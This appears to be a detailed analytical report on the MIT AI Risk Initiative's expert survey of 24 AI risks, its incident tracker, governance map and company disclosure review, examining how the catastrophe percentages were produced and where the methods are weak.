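Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Lack of transparency had the most self-declared experts (163) and environmental harm the fewest (34). The experts assessed each risk under two scenarios for the five years to September 2030. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The team deliberately kept both definitions brief.

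### From 100 points to a percentage

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was. The researchers described the levels for ten areas of harm, adapting scales by Simon Mylius and by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The table shows four of the ten areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss (US$) | Democracy | Privacy |
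|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under 10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained leak of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Injuries but no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million | Election interference | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 million to 100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
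| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Data of more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | 100 billion to over 10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy | Total surveillance state |

A risk can do several kinds of harm at once. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, the team told experts to use the highest severity level that applied. An event that would cost US$100 billion but kill nobody therefore counts as catastrophic.

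Suppose an expert puts 5 points on negligible, 15 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. Multiplying each share by the number of its level gives the expert's mean severity:

(0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.45

By putting 20 points on the top level, the expert estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe. A second expert who puts 5 points on minor, 45 on substantial and 50 on severe also has a mean of 3.45, but sees no chance of catastrophe. If these two were the whole panel, the published result would be a mean severity of 3.45 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, although neither expert estimated 10%.

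### The risks they rated highest

The team highlighted the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The five means fall between "substantial" and "severe" and differ by at most 0.05.

| Risk | Self-declared experts | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
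| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | under 10% |

The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping: they drew many random samples from the experts' answers and recalculated the average each time. The intervals show how much each average depends on which experts answered, but they don't account for errors the whole panel shares. The intervals in the table overlap too much to establish the order of the risks, and the interval for false information extends below 10%.

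Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe would give a different top five. Saeri and colleagues report that the chance of catastrophe from AI systems pursuing their own goals fell by 8 percentage points to 9% under mitigations, so it must have started at about 17%. The chance for governance failure was about 14%. Both are higher than the chance for false information, which made the list because experts expected it to do a lot of harm below the catastrophic level.

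The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), and power centralisation and unemployment with inequality (11% each). Only three of these five were also in the top five under business as usual.

Competitive dynamics, the race between companies or countries to be first, fell by about 10 points. One panellist thought developers could easily slow the race by forming a jointly owned insurance company and policing each other through it, but was less sure about races between countries. Power centralisation fell less. Panellists argued that the companies developing AI are also best placed to profit from it, and that safety measures do not address market power.

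The panel may also have lowered its ratings of some risks more than others because those ratings started higher. The researchers mention this explanation and two others, that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce or may know of work already under way. The study's design cannot separate the three, so a large fall in a rating is weak evidence that the risk is easy to deal with.

Every risk stayed at 5% or more even with mitigations. The format may explain some of that, since people who have to divide points among five options tend to put a few in each. Lack of transparency, for example, was still rated at least 5%, although one panellist argued that it does no meaningful harm to society except by making other risks worse.

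### Who would be harmed and who should act

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for addressing it. Vulnerability combined exposure to AI with the harm a group would suffer. Responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm.

AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees whose managers use AI to make decisions about them, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all risks. Developers had medians of 3 to 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damaged reputations. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, had a median of 2 for most risks.

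The experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers, and of governments, regulators and standards bodies, at 4 to 5. They rated that of affected stakeholders at 2 to 3. The rating for users is less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility as at most moderate in their results, but as moderate to high for many risks in their discussion.

The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and enough of them fell exactly on it (more than 60% in the paper's main text, more than 50% in its supplement). Experts largely agreed about who is most exposed, reaching consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but they reached it on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

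Some panellists disagreed about responsibility on principle. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that blaming the manufacturer for stabbings would only lead to blunt knives. Another thought that a company that replaces its call centre with chatbots should look after the staff, and that the chatbots' developer has no such duty, just as the makers of solar panels owe nothing to coal miners. A third rated governments "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that a judge is responsible for holding criminals to account but not for the crimes themselves.

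The third argument shows a problem with using a combined rating. A government has a clear duty to act against fraud and some ability to do so, but usually plays little part in causing it, and the survey did not let experts rate these separately. The researchers acknowledge this limit and note that better evidence could settle many disagreements about vulnerability, but that disagreements about responsibility depend on values.

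The team concludes that those who could reduce the risks have too little incentive to do so, because others would suffer most of the harm. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Slattery said that laws and treaties may therefore become necessary. The researchers compare this to aviation, where passengers are more vulnerable to crashes than engineers are, but strict standards and liability make manufacturers careful. AI may need similar rules, but the experts did not rate any specific policy, and few of them worked for the developers they held responsible.

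Among 14 sectors, the experts rated information and national security as the most vulnerable, closely followed by finance. Health care had a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Accommodation and food, agriculture and manufacturing, and arts and entertainment were rated lowest, at 2 to 3. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported that the panel included two employees of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the study. Two people could not have changed the result for finance much.

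Sector names can be misleading. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses "information" to mean publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, but both universities' press releases called it information technology. The low-rated "accommodation, food and other services" sector includes charities and religious organisations. A panellist objected that attacks on these can be especially harmful, citing the 2022 theft from the International Committee of the Red Cross of data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

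### What worried the panel most

In a separate question, the team showed every expert all 24 risks and asked which three they were most concerned about. Nobody's expertise limited the choice. The answers were widely spread:

- weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8%
- power centralisation, 23.5%
- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, 22.1%
- loss of consensus reality, 21.6%
- dangerous capabilities, 21.6%

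These percentages fit 213 answers and cannot come from 272, so part of the panel evidently skipped the question.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be struck by risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale does not measure. The experts' comments support the second explanation. One expert left out risks that governments and companies would probably deal with soon, such as data leaks, and chose overreliance because it develops silently and is hard to reverse. Another chose loss of human agency partly because too few people would work on it. A list of concerns is therefore useful for finding neglected problems, while the severity ratings are closer to what a regulator needs to compare expected damage.

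### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what the panel believed and the 10% line as a convenient reference level. They warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across that line. Several factors suggest that the figures are too high, and others make them hard to interpret in either direction.

The panelists work on AI risk, and people who think the dangers are trivial are less likely to choose that career or volunteer for the survey. The experts also rated the risks they knew best, which may be the ones that worry them most. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The researchers accept all of this, but they chose specialists because a generalist might not be able to tell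 24 technical risks apart.

The panel included sceptics, such as an expert on AI welfare who thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk as described amounts to nothing. But because the team reports averages, a few very high estimates can raise a result considerably. One panellist, for example, put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40%.

A bigger problem is that the survey had no level for financial losses between US$10 billion and US$100 billion, and one participant asked where to put them. The researchers created this gap when they raised the bar for a catastrophic loss from the lower figure to the higher one. They made the change after testing the survey on six experts who thought aloud as they answered, because estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime were already above US$10 billion.

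The higher bar may still be too low for some risks. Several comments refer to a catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", which isn't in the scale but equals US$100 billion spread over five years. These panellists added up ordinary losses and concluded that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks were already catastrophic. The question allowed this, because it asked how likely each level of harm was over five years and did not require a single event. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning US$100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if AI made society richer overall.

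Some experts may therefore have been thinking of frequent hacking when they gave the estimates behind the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, while others were thinking of a pandemic. The published averages don't show how much each group contributed.

It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would cause. When Slattery (2026) announced the study in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might just have become associated with dangers that exist anyway. A panellist raised the same issue using the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some patients seem healthier than they are and delays their transplants. The number of deaths attributed to the formula depends on whether it is compared with a perfect test or with no test.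 A better question would have asked how much harm AI would add to what would happen without it.

The ten areas of harm are also hard to compare. The researchers themselves say that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The level below, "severe", has a stranger pairing of a leak of more than a million people's data with hundreds of thousands of deaths. Such leaks are common, so a risk that involves personal data can easily score a 4. The team replies that it needed one scale for very different harms, used the best it could find, and would have to run a separate Delphi study to produce a better one.

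The two scenarios were loosely described, and experts interpreted them differently. For dangerous capabilities, one expert took "pragmatic mitigations" to include controls on computing power and compulsory tests before release. Others assumed low-cost measures that would change little, and one objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nobody looks for savings on nuclear safety. The researchers had considered a more exact definition, such as a share of national income, but thought that even specialists would not know what a given share could buy. They admit that the loose wording makes the difference between the scenarios noisier.

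Forecasting tournaments cited by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 much lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone is about 60 times the higher figure. However, at least one tournament defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from asking specialists instead of forecasters.

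The researchers also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of US$200 billion. This offers little support, because estimates of 2% and 20% would agree by that standard, and 1,000 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million.

The paper nevertheless calls a 10% chance of catastrophe "intolerable" by the standards of many risk frameworks, and cites American guidelines on dam safety. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because engineers estimate the chance of a dam failing and causing a flood from its structure and the records of other dams. The panel's 10% is an average of opinions about events that may include a costly year for fraud. It does justify taking the risks seriously, which is closer to Slattery's claim, quoted by Burnham in *These are the most urgent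 AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that they are "worth paying attention to now".

### Why the percentages do not add up to one number

The study does not contain enough information to combine its 24 estimates into a single chance of catastrophe. For example, an AI-designed virus that killed two million people could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics, so adding those three percentages would count one disaster three times.

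The combined risk depends heavily on how much the individual risks overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. The experts did not estimate how the risks overlap, so their answers cannot show which case is closer to the truth. MIT Sloan warned readers in its press release not to combine the figures.

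However, the overall chance of a catastrophe cannot be smaller than the largest chance for a single risk, so the panel's estimates imply at least a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe of some kind. Noetel told the University of Queensland that, unless something changes, there is "at least a 10 per cent chance" of a catastrophic outcome. This is correct as a minimum, but it makes a threshold for individual risks sound like an overall forecast.

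Several news reports went further:

- Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities to do with weapons or inflict harm that might cost millions of lives. This merges two risks of about 21% each. The chance of one or the other would be anywhere between 21.5% and 42.5%, depending on how far they overlap, and the harm might be financial. The article also implied that all five risks on its list stayed above 10% with mitigations, when two of them fell below.
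- International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) had a headline stating that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The 21.5% is the average probability that the experts gave, and the share of experts who think such a thing possible is probably much higher. The article also reported a single 20% chance that AI would do something catastrophic.
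- CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reported "10% odds" of catastrophic harm from rogue or weaponised AI. The panel's figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons were 12% each with mitigations and about 21% without.

The project's own website may encourage the second mistake. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* labels its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although nobody chose a single level. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was more careful. It gave the two 12% figures separately, explained that they assumed mitigations, and added that the chances exceeded 20% without them.

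### Why the charts leave out AI welfare

The experts also rated AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, but Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their charts. None of the ten areas of harm included harm to an AI system, so experts were told to adapt the one on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk.

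The other questions worked no better. Every group and sector on the list consisted of people, so no one could rate an AI system as vulnerable. When the experts assigned responsibility, some were thinking of harm to AI systems, and others of harm to people who wrongly believe that a machine has feelings. The survey has the same gap for animals, which it barely covered.

The researchers put the full ratings in a supplement and caution that the low scores for AI welfare do not mean the risk is unimportant. But they still count AI welfare in their headline results, so their claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe relies partly on answers they advise readers not to interpret. It would have been safer to limit the claim to the other 23 risks. Because its ratings were low, AI welfare is probably also one of the six risks below 10% under business as usual. If so, 18 of 23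 is a fairer count of the risks at 10% or more than 18 of 24.

### How the Australian public compares

In March 2024, Noetel, Saeri and Graham reported the results of the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, a national survey of 1,141 people. Eight in ten agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and about nine in ten supported a new government body to regulate AI.

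The public worried most about AI acting against human values, its misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and job losses. It worried least about surveillance and biased decisions. The experts shared the concern about weapons and cyberattacks, but more than a fifth put disinformation, surveillance and influence among their top three concerns. The surveys used different lists of risks and different questions, and the public rated its level of concern while the experts divided points among outcomes, so only large differences between the groups are meaningful.

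## Using the taxonomies to sort incidents, laws and company documents

The team built its categories to sort published lists of possible risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now also uses them to sort news reports of harm, laws and policies, and companies' public statements. These texts are harder to classify. Risk frameworks usually name each risk, while a journalist describes what happened to someone and leaves readers to decide what kind of risk it was. A law can deal with a risk without naming it.

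All three projects also involve far more reading, so a language model does most of the sorting, using written definitions of the categories. The AI Incident Tracker puts each incident in one subdomain, as the Repository does with each risk. The governance map scores every document against all 24 subdomains, and the company review records whether each company acknowledges each of the 24 risks. So a law on privacy and fraud counts under both subdomains, but an incident involving both counts under only one.

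### The AI Incident Tracker

The Tracker draws on the AI Incident Database, where the Responsible AI Collaborative collects reports of harm and near harm from specialists and the public. By September 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1697. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the Tracker covers 1,600 of the incidents.

The tool described in Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) makes two requests to a language model for each incident. In the first, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and classifies the incident under both taxonomies. In the second, it rates how severe each harm was. For this step the model receives only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The tool stores a short reason for every decision, which helps people trace mistakes. The company Arcola AI now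 runs the process.

Mylius needed a separate scale for harm because the Domain Taxonomy sorts risks and has no categories for deaths, lost money or damaged property. He adapted ten categories from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which the expert survey also drew on. The categories cover injuries and deaths, lost money, privacy breaches, unequal treatment, toxic content, environmental damage, and harm to infrastructure, property, democratic norms or people's rights.

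The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse, for a total of 13 categories. As in the expert survey, each category has five levels, and the "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

The Tracker's charts let users select incidents by their highest rating in any category, but Mylius did not claim that a level means the same thing in every category. Selecting incidents this way can therefore mean comparing unlike harms, which was also a problem in the expert survey. The ratings are safer for comparing incidents within one category.

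Two incidents from September 2026 show how hard it can be to choose a single subdomain. In one, an AI tool that writes up medical appointments falsely recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The error could count as false information or as a lack of capability. In the other, a former police officer in California used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman and her romantic partners. The nearest categories are loss of privacy, surveillance "at scale", and fraud and targeted manipulation, but none fits well.

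### What the reported incidents show

Malicious use is the largest domain in the Tracker, followed by system failures. Most malicious incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and that subdomain's share of all incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that systems for generating images, voices or video account for around half of all incidents.

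System failures have the most entries in the Repository, but not among the incidents. The causes also differ. The model classified about half of the incidents as intentional, compared with 35% of the Repository's entries, and 2% as arising before deployment, compared with 13%. The gap in timing is probably weak evidence of when faults begin, since a news report usually covers harm to someone after a system's release.

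The share of incidents that the model attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This does not mean that systems failed less often. If failures doubled from 50 to 100 a year while all incidents rose from 100 to 400, the share of failures would halve. The Tracker also cannot show whether fraud itself grew as fast as reports of it.

The database misses most harm from AI. Daniel Atherton, an editor there, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those stories. Laws in the EU and California require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities. A convincing deepfake of a politician is therefore likely to reach the database, while a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never know there was anything to report.

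The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the Tracker cannot measure diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Experts in the survey rated unemployment and inequality among the risks most likely to remain catastrophic even with mitigations, so a low count of such incidents does not show that these risks are low.

After spot checks, Mylius estimated that for about 20% of incidents, the model's severity rating might be one or two levels away from what a person would choose, with more disagreement in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers.

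The classification by legal risk level looks especially unstable. An earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, put 3% of incidents in the EU AI Act's "unacceptable" level and 35% in "high risk". The initiative now gives 5% and 26%. New incidents could explain the change, but so could new instructions or a new model.

Queensland researchers had little to do with the Tracker. The clearest sign of their involvement is that the Initiative thanks Noetel for feedback on a test of the classifier.

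### Mapping laws and policies

The governance map covers documents in AGORA, CSET's archive of AI-related laws, regulations and standards. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues published a pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, on 15 October 2025. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. Saeri, Graham and Noetel are among the pilot's nine authors.

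CSET named the winning model in its announcement but gave no agreement scores. The reviewers had to make 24 judgements about risks alone for each of the six documents, so they supplied more evidence than the number of documents might suggest. But six documents cannot represent an archive that ranges from executive orders to technical standards.

In April 2026, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update covering more than 1,000 documents, with new labels for legal status, stage in an AI system's life and type of technology. According to an online summary of the update, the team also replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one. Scores should become more consistent because there are fewer levels to disagree about, even if the model reads the documents no better.

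*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-point scale for how well a document covers a risk. A document scores 1 if it never mentions the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly, and 3 if it describes clear measures against it, typically in at least a paragraph.

The map's five most covered risks are security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The ranking of governance failure is doubtful because the model tends to count documents that describe a regulator's powers, even though the rules exclude them unless they also explain how oversight might fail. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that this finding was unreliable. The MIT AI Risk Repository still ranks governance failure second, with a more general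 warning that the model overestimates coverage in documents that use governance language.

The documents refer most often to the public administration, scientific research, information, and national security sectors. They rarely cover food and accommodation, real estate, or management and support services. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* adds that the documents usually assign oversight and enforcement to government bodies and put duties on developers and deployers. They cover deploying and monitoring systems more than collecting data.

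According to the same summary, 44% of the documents classified as binding law are in force, 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals. A risk covered by many documents may therefore still lack strong protection, because most of those documents could be bills that failed.

### Comparing laws with expert opinion

Hung and colleagues examined 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents to see whether lawmakers address the sectors that the 272 experts thought most vulnerable. Saeri is a co-author, listed under MIT FutureTech, but Graham and Noetel are not co-authors.

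To calculate the divergence, the researchers converted each expert rating of a sector's vulnerability to a risk from a five-point scale to a scale of 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, if experts rate finance at 4 for fraud, the converted rating is (4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75. If 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, the divergence is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. A second version of the score also accounts for how many of those documents discuss the subject in depth.

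By these measures, finance and health care receive little attention relative to how vulnerable they are. Most documents that mention a risk or sector give it no more than a few sentences.

Hung and colleagues point out that a vulnerability rating and a share of documents are different quantities, and that nearly every sector will show a positive gap because few documents mention every sector. To combine the 24 risks, they square each gap before averaging, so a negative gap, where a sector gets more attention than its vulnerability suggests, also adds to the total. Such gaps should be rare.

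A larger problem is that AGORA usually leaves out general laws. Banks must obey rules on fraud and fair lending whether or not they use AI, and hospitals must protect patients' privacy. Finance and health care may look neglected because they already have many laws of their own. Hung and colleagues present the gaps only as places to investigate further, which is as much as the evidence supports.

### What companies acknowledge

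Queensland researchers had a much larger part in the company review, *Unmitigated?*. Saeri managed the project, collected data and did the statistical analysis. Graham collected data and wrote the first draft, and Noetel helped design the method. A fourth author, Kun Zhao, also lists the university as an affiliation. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, as it had with the expert survey. Some of the Initiative's funders are among the companies studied, though Saeri and colleagues say that none influenced the work.

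The team took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. Searches produced 13,999 results, which a language model screened and a person then reviewed, leaving 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. Software found passages that mention AI and its risks, and a model judged whether each passage acknowledged any of the 24 risks. People then checked all 4,800 combinations of company and risk. The team also emailed companies to ask for corrections, and 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.

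An acknowledgement is a public statement that a risk exists or matters, even if the company does nothing about it. Of the largest 100 companies, 68 acknowledged at least one risk. Each company in the random sample counts as nine companies, so if 35 companies in the sample acknowledged a risk, the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 68 + (9 × 35) = 383, or 38%. The 95% interval is 30% to 46%.

Discrimination was the risk companies mentioned most often (41% of the largest 100), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud (29%), loss of privacy (26%) and the devaluation of human creativity (25%). How severe experts rated a risk had no clear relationship with how often companies mentioned it (a rank correlation of −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28). Companies in more vulnerable sectors mentioned risks more often, by about 7 percentage points for each point on the experts' scale.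 Companies in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk still failed to mention it 77% of the time.

Weapons and cyberattacks seem to be the exception, as a risk that experts rated severe and companies often mention. This is probably because the category is broad. The example passage in Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* is a company's warning that criminals can use AI to improve scams and phishing. A bank that worries about phishing is counted as acknowledging the same subdomain as one that worries about biological weapons, and phishing is a much more common concern in business.

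Companies did not mention several other severe risks in their annual reports, partly because they write those reports for investors. A company has good reason to warn shareholders about a discrimination lawsuit, but almost none to list its own growing power as a danger to society. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) coded the annual filings of US-listed companies by hand, using the MIT categories for risks to society. Saeri and colleagues cite research that found mostly legal and competitive concerns in such filings.

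Companies also don't necessarily ignore the risks they fail to mention. Among the largest 100, 71 reported some mitigation, so at least three described a response without acknowledging any of the 24 risks. Conversely, a company can name a risk and do nothing about it. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose shares were not publicly traded.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to sort 9,821 annual reports from British companies and found passages about actual harm in only seven. The researchers attribute the low number to companies rarely reporting incidents in annual reports.

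Saeri and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose AI risks in three tiers: a short list for every large company, further risks for vulnerable sectors, and others that depend on whether a company develops, deploys or supplies AI. They point to climate reporting, where British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after disclosure became compulsory. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because tonnes of carbon are easier for investors to compare than vague statements about misalignment. Requiring companies to link each risk to a mitigation, as Saeri and colleagues propose, would help.

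### Using one vocabulary across the projects

The shared categories let readers compare subjects across collections that would otherwise use different terms. The Initiative has built a prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, that uses these categories to connect the datasets. The table lists the five risks that the governance map covers most and the five it covers least.

| Risk | Governance map | Risk frameworks that discuss it | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it |
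|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities | Among most covered | 34% | 15% |
| Governance failure | Among most covered (doubtful) | 27% | 7% |
| Capability and robustness | Among most covered | 56% | 18% |
| Loss of privacy | Among most covered | 56% | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | Among most covered | 30% | 19% |
| Environmental harm | Among least covered | 38% | 16% |
| Power centralisation | Among least covered | 41% | 0% |
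| Devaluation of human effort | Among least covered | 32% | 25% |
| Multi-agent risks | Among least covered | 7% | 1% |
| AI welfare | Among least covered | 3% | 0% |

Two-fifths of the frameworks discuss power centralisation and the experts put it among the five most severe risks, but AI-specific laws seldom cover it and none of the largest companies mentions it. Competition law, which AGORA would not usually include, may fill part of the gap.

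### Do independent coders agree?

These comparisons depend on coders applying the categories the same way. The Repository team has not tested this with outside coders, so the best available evidence comes from the later projects.

A common measure of agreement is kappa, which allows for matches that happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each say that half of a set of companies acknowledge a risk, they would agree on about half the companies by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

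The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two people with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents separately, then agreed on a shared set of answers. The Initiative compared eight language models' classifications with those answers. For ratings on an ordered scale, it used a weighted form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from the company review.

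| Task | Two people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Company review: does a company acknowledge any AI risk? | 0.43–0.72 | 0.64–0.88 |
| Incidents: how severe was each type of harm? | 0.31 | Several models matched or exceeded 0.31 |
| Incidents: which EU AI Act risk level applies? | 0.56 | Four of eight models scored below 0 at first |

The company review's figures are encouraging, but they measure agreement on whether a company mentions any AI risk. Most users will ask the harder question of which of the 24 risks it mentions.

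The low score for severity may be partly due to the measure used, kappa. Most incidents probably cause only a few types of harm, so both people would have chosen "negligible" for the rest. When one answer is so common, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. The pilot covered only ten types of harm, so at least three of the Tracker's 13 remain untested.

The Initiative counted exact matches for the Causal Taxonomy, the domains and the subdomains. On causes, every model matched the shared answers more often than the two people had matched each other. On subdomains, the models that fell short of the two people's match rate did so by about one incident.

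These results do not fully support the Initiative's statement that the model's accuracy is "comparable" to people's. The comparison favours the models because they were scored against answers that two people had discussed and corrected, while each person was scored against the other's uncorrected first attempt. The Initiative also improved its instructions for the EU AI Act by having a model study the disagreements on these ten incidents, then tested the new instructions on the same ten. It acknowledges the small sample and plans a larger study with incidents held back for checking.

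Models also differ in how often they repeat their own answers. Over three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. To improve reliability, outside researchers had a model sort each incident three times for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes occasional mistakes but not those the model makes every time. The study also reused the Repository's labels for its risks, so it did not test those labels either.

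None of this shows whether two people outside the team, using only the published definitions, would put a risk from the Repository in the same subdomain. Ten items are too few to measure that. If two coders agreed on seven of ten, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 35% and 93%, while the same rate on 200 items would narrow the range to about 64% to 76%. A useful test would give 200 entries, about an eighth of those the team has already classified, to outside coders who don't know the team's unwritten habits. It would include many borderline cases, such as weapons and dangerous capabilities.

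## How far policymakers, companies and researchers have used the work

Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders can apply the Repository's categories consistently, but outsiders use them anyway. Evidence of that use comes in three grades:

- **Attention:** people visit the website, cite the papers or write about them.
- **Adoption:** someone sorts their own material by the project's categories, or builds a tool from them.
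- **Effect:** a decision comes out differently, for example because a company tests for a risk it would otherwise have missed.

Attention to the work is easy to measure, and people can trace its adoption through papers and products. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed a decision, because few organisations explain their decisions and even fewer know what they would have done without a particular list of risks.

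### Attention

The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes its own figures for its reach. They cover all its work, not only the Repository.

| Measure | The project's own figure |
|---|---|
| Website users | over 370,000 |
| Website views | over 800,000 |
| Links from other websites | over 4,500, from more than 1,600 sites |
| Newsletter followers | over 5,000 |
| Expressions of interest in collaborating | over 500 |
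| Citations | over 360 |
| Presentations and other engagements | over 50 |
| Media mentions | over 20 |

The website's user total may overstate the number of people who visited. Web statistics usually count browsers, so someone who opens the site on a phone and a laptop counts as two users. In August 2024, Slattery told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that more than 35,000 people had used the website less than a week after its launch, which is nearly a tenth of the total. Users have viewed about two pages each on average, which suggests that most looked only briefly. But the database is a spreadsheet that anyone can copy, and the website's figures would not show whether a visitor copied it and kept using it.

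Engagement drops steeply as it requires more commitment. The number of newsletter followers is a little over 1% of the number of website users, and the number of expressions of interest is about 0.1%.

The Initiative counts more than 360 citations in about two years, which is close to the pace of Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy, with 668 after nearly three and a half years. The Initiative's count may include its other papers, though, and researchers often cite a survey of their field in an introduction without using it.

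The engagements include talks at NIST and at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. An invitation to speak shows that someone at the agency was interested in the work, but not that the agency has adopted it. The SEC would be adopting the Repository if, for example, it asked companies to report AI risks under the Repository's headings.

### What the international reports cite it for

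The most prominent policy documents that cite the Repository are the two editions of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence written for policymakers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 independent experts wrote the second edition, advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and of bodies such as the EU and the UN.

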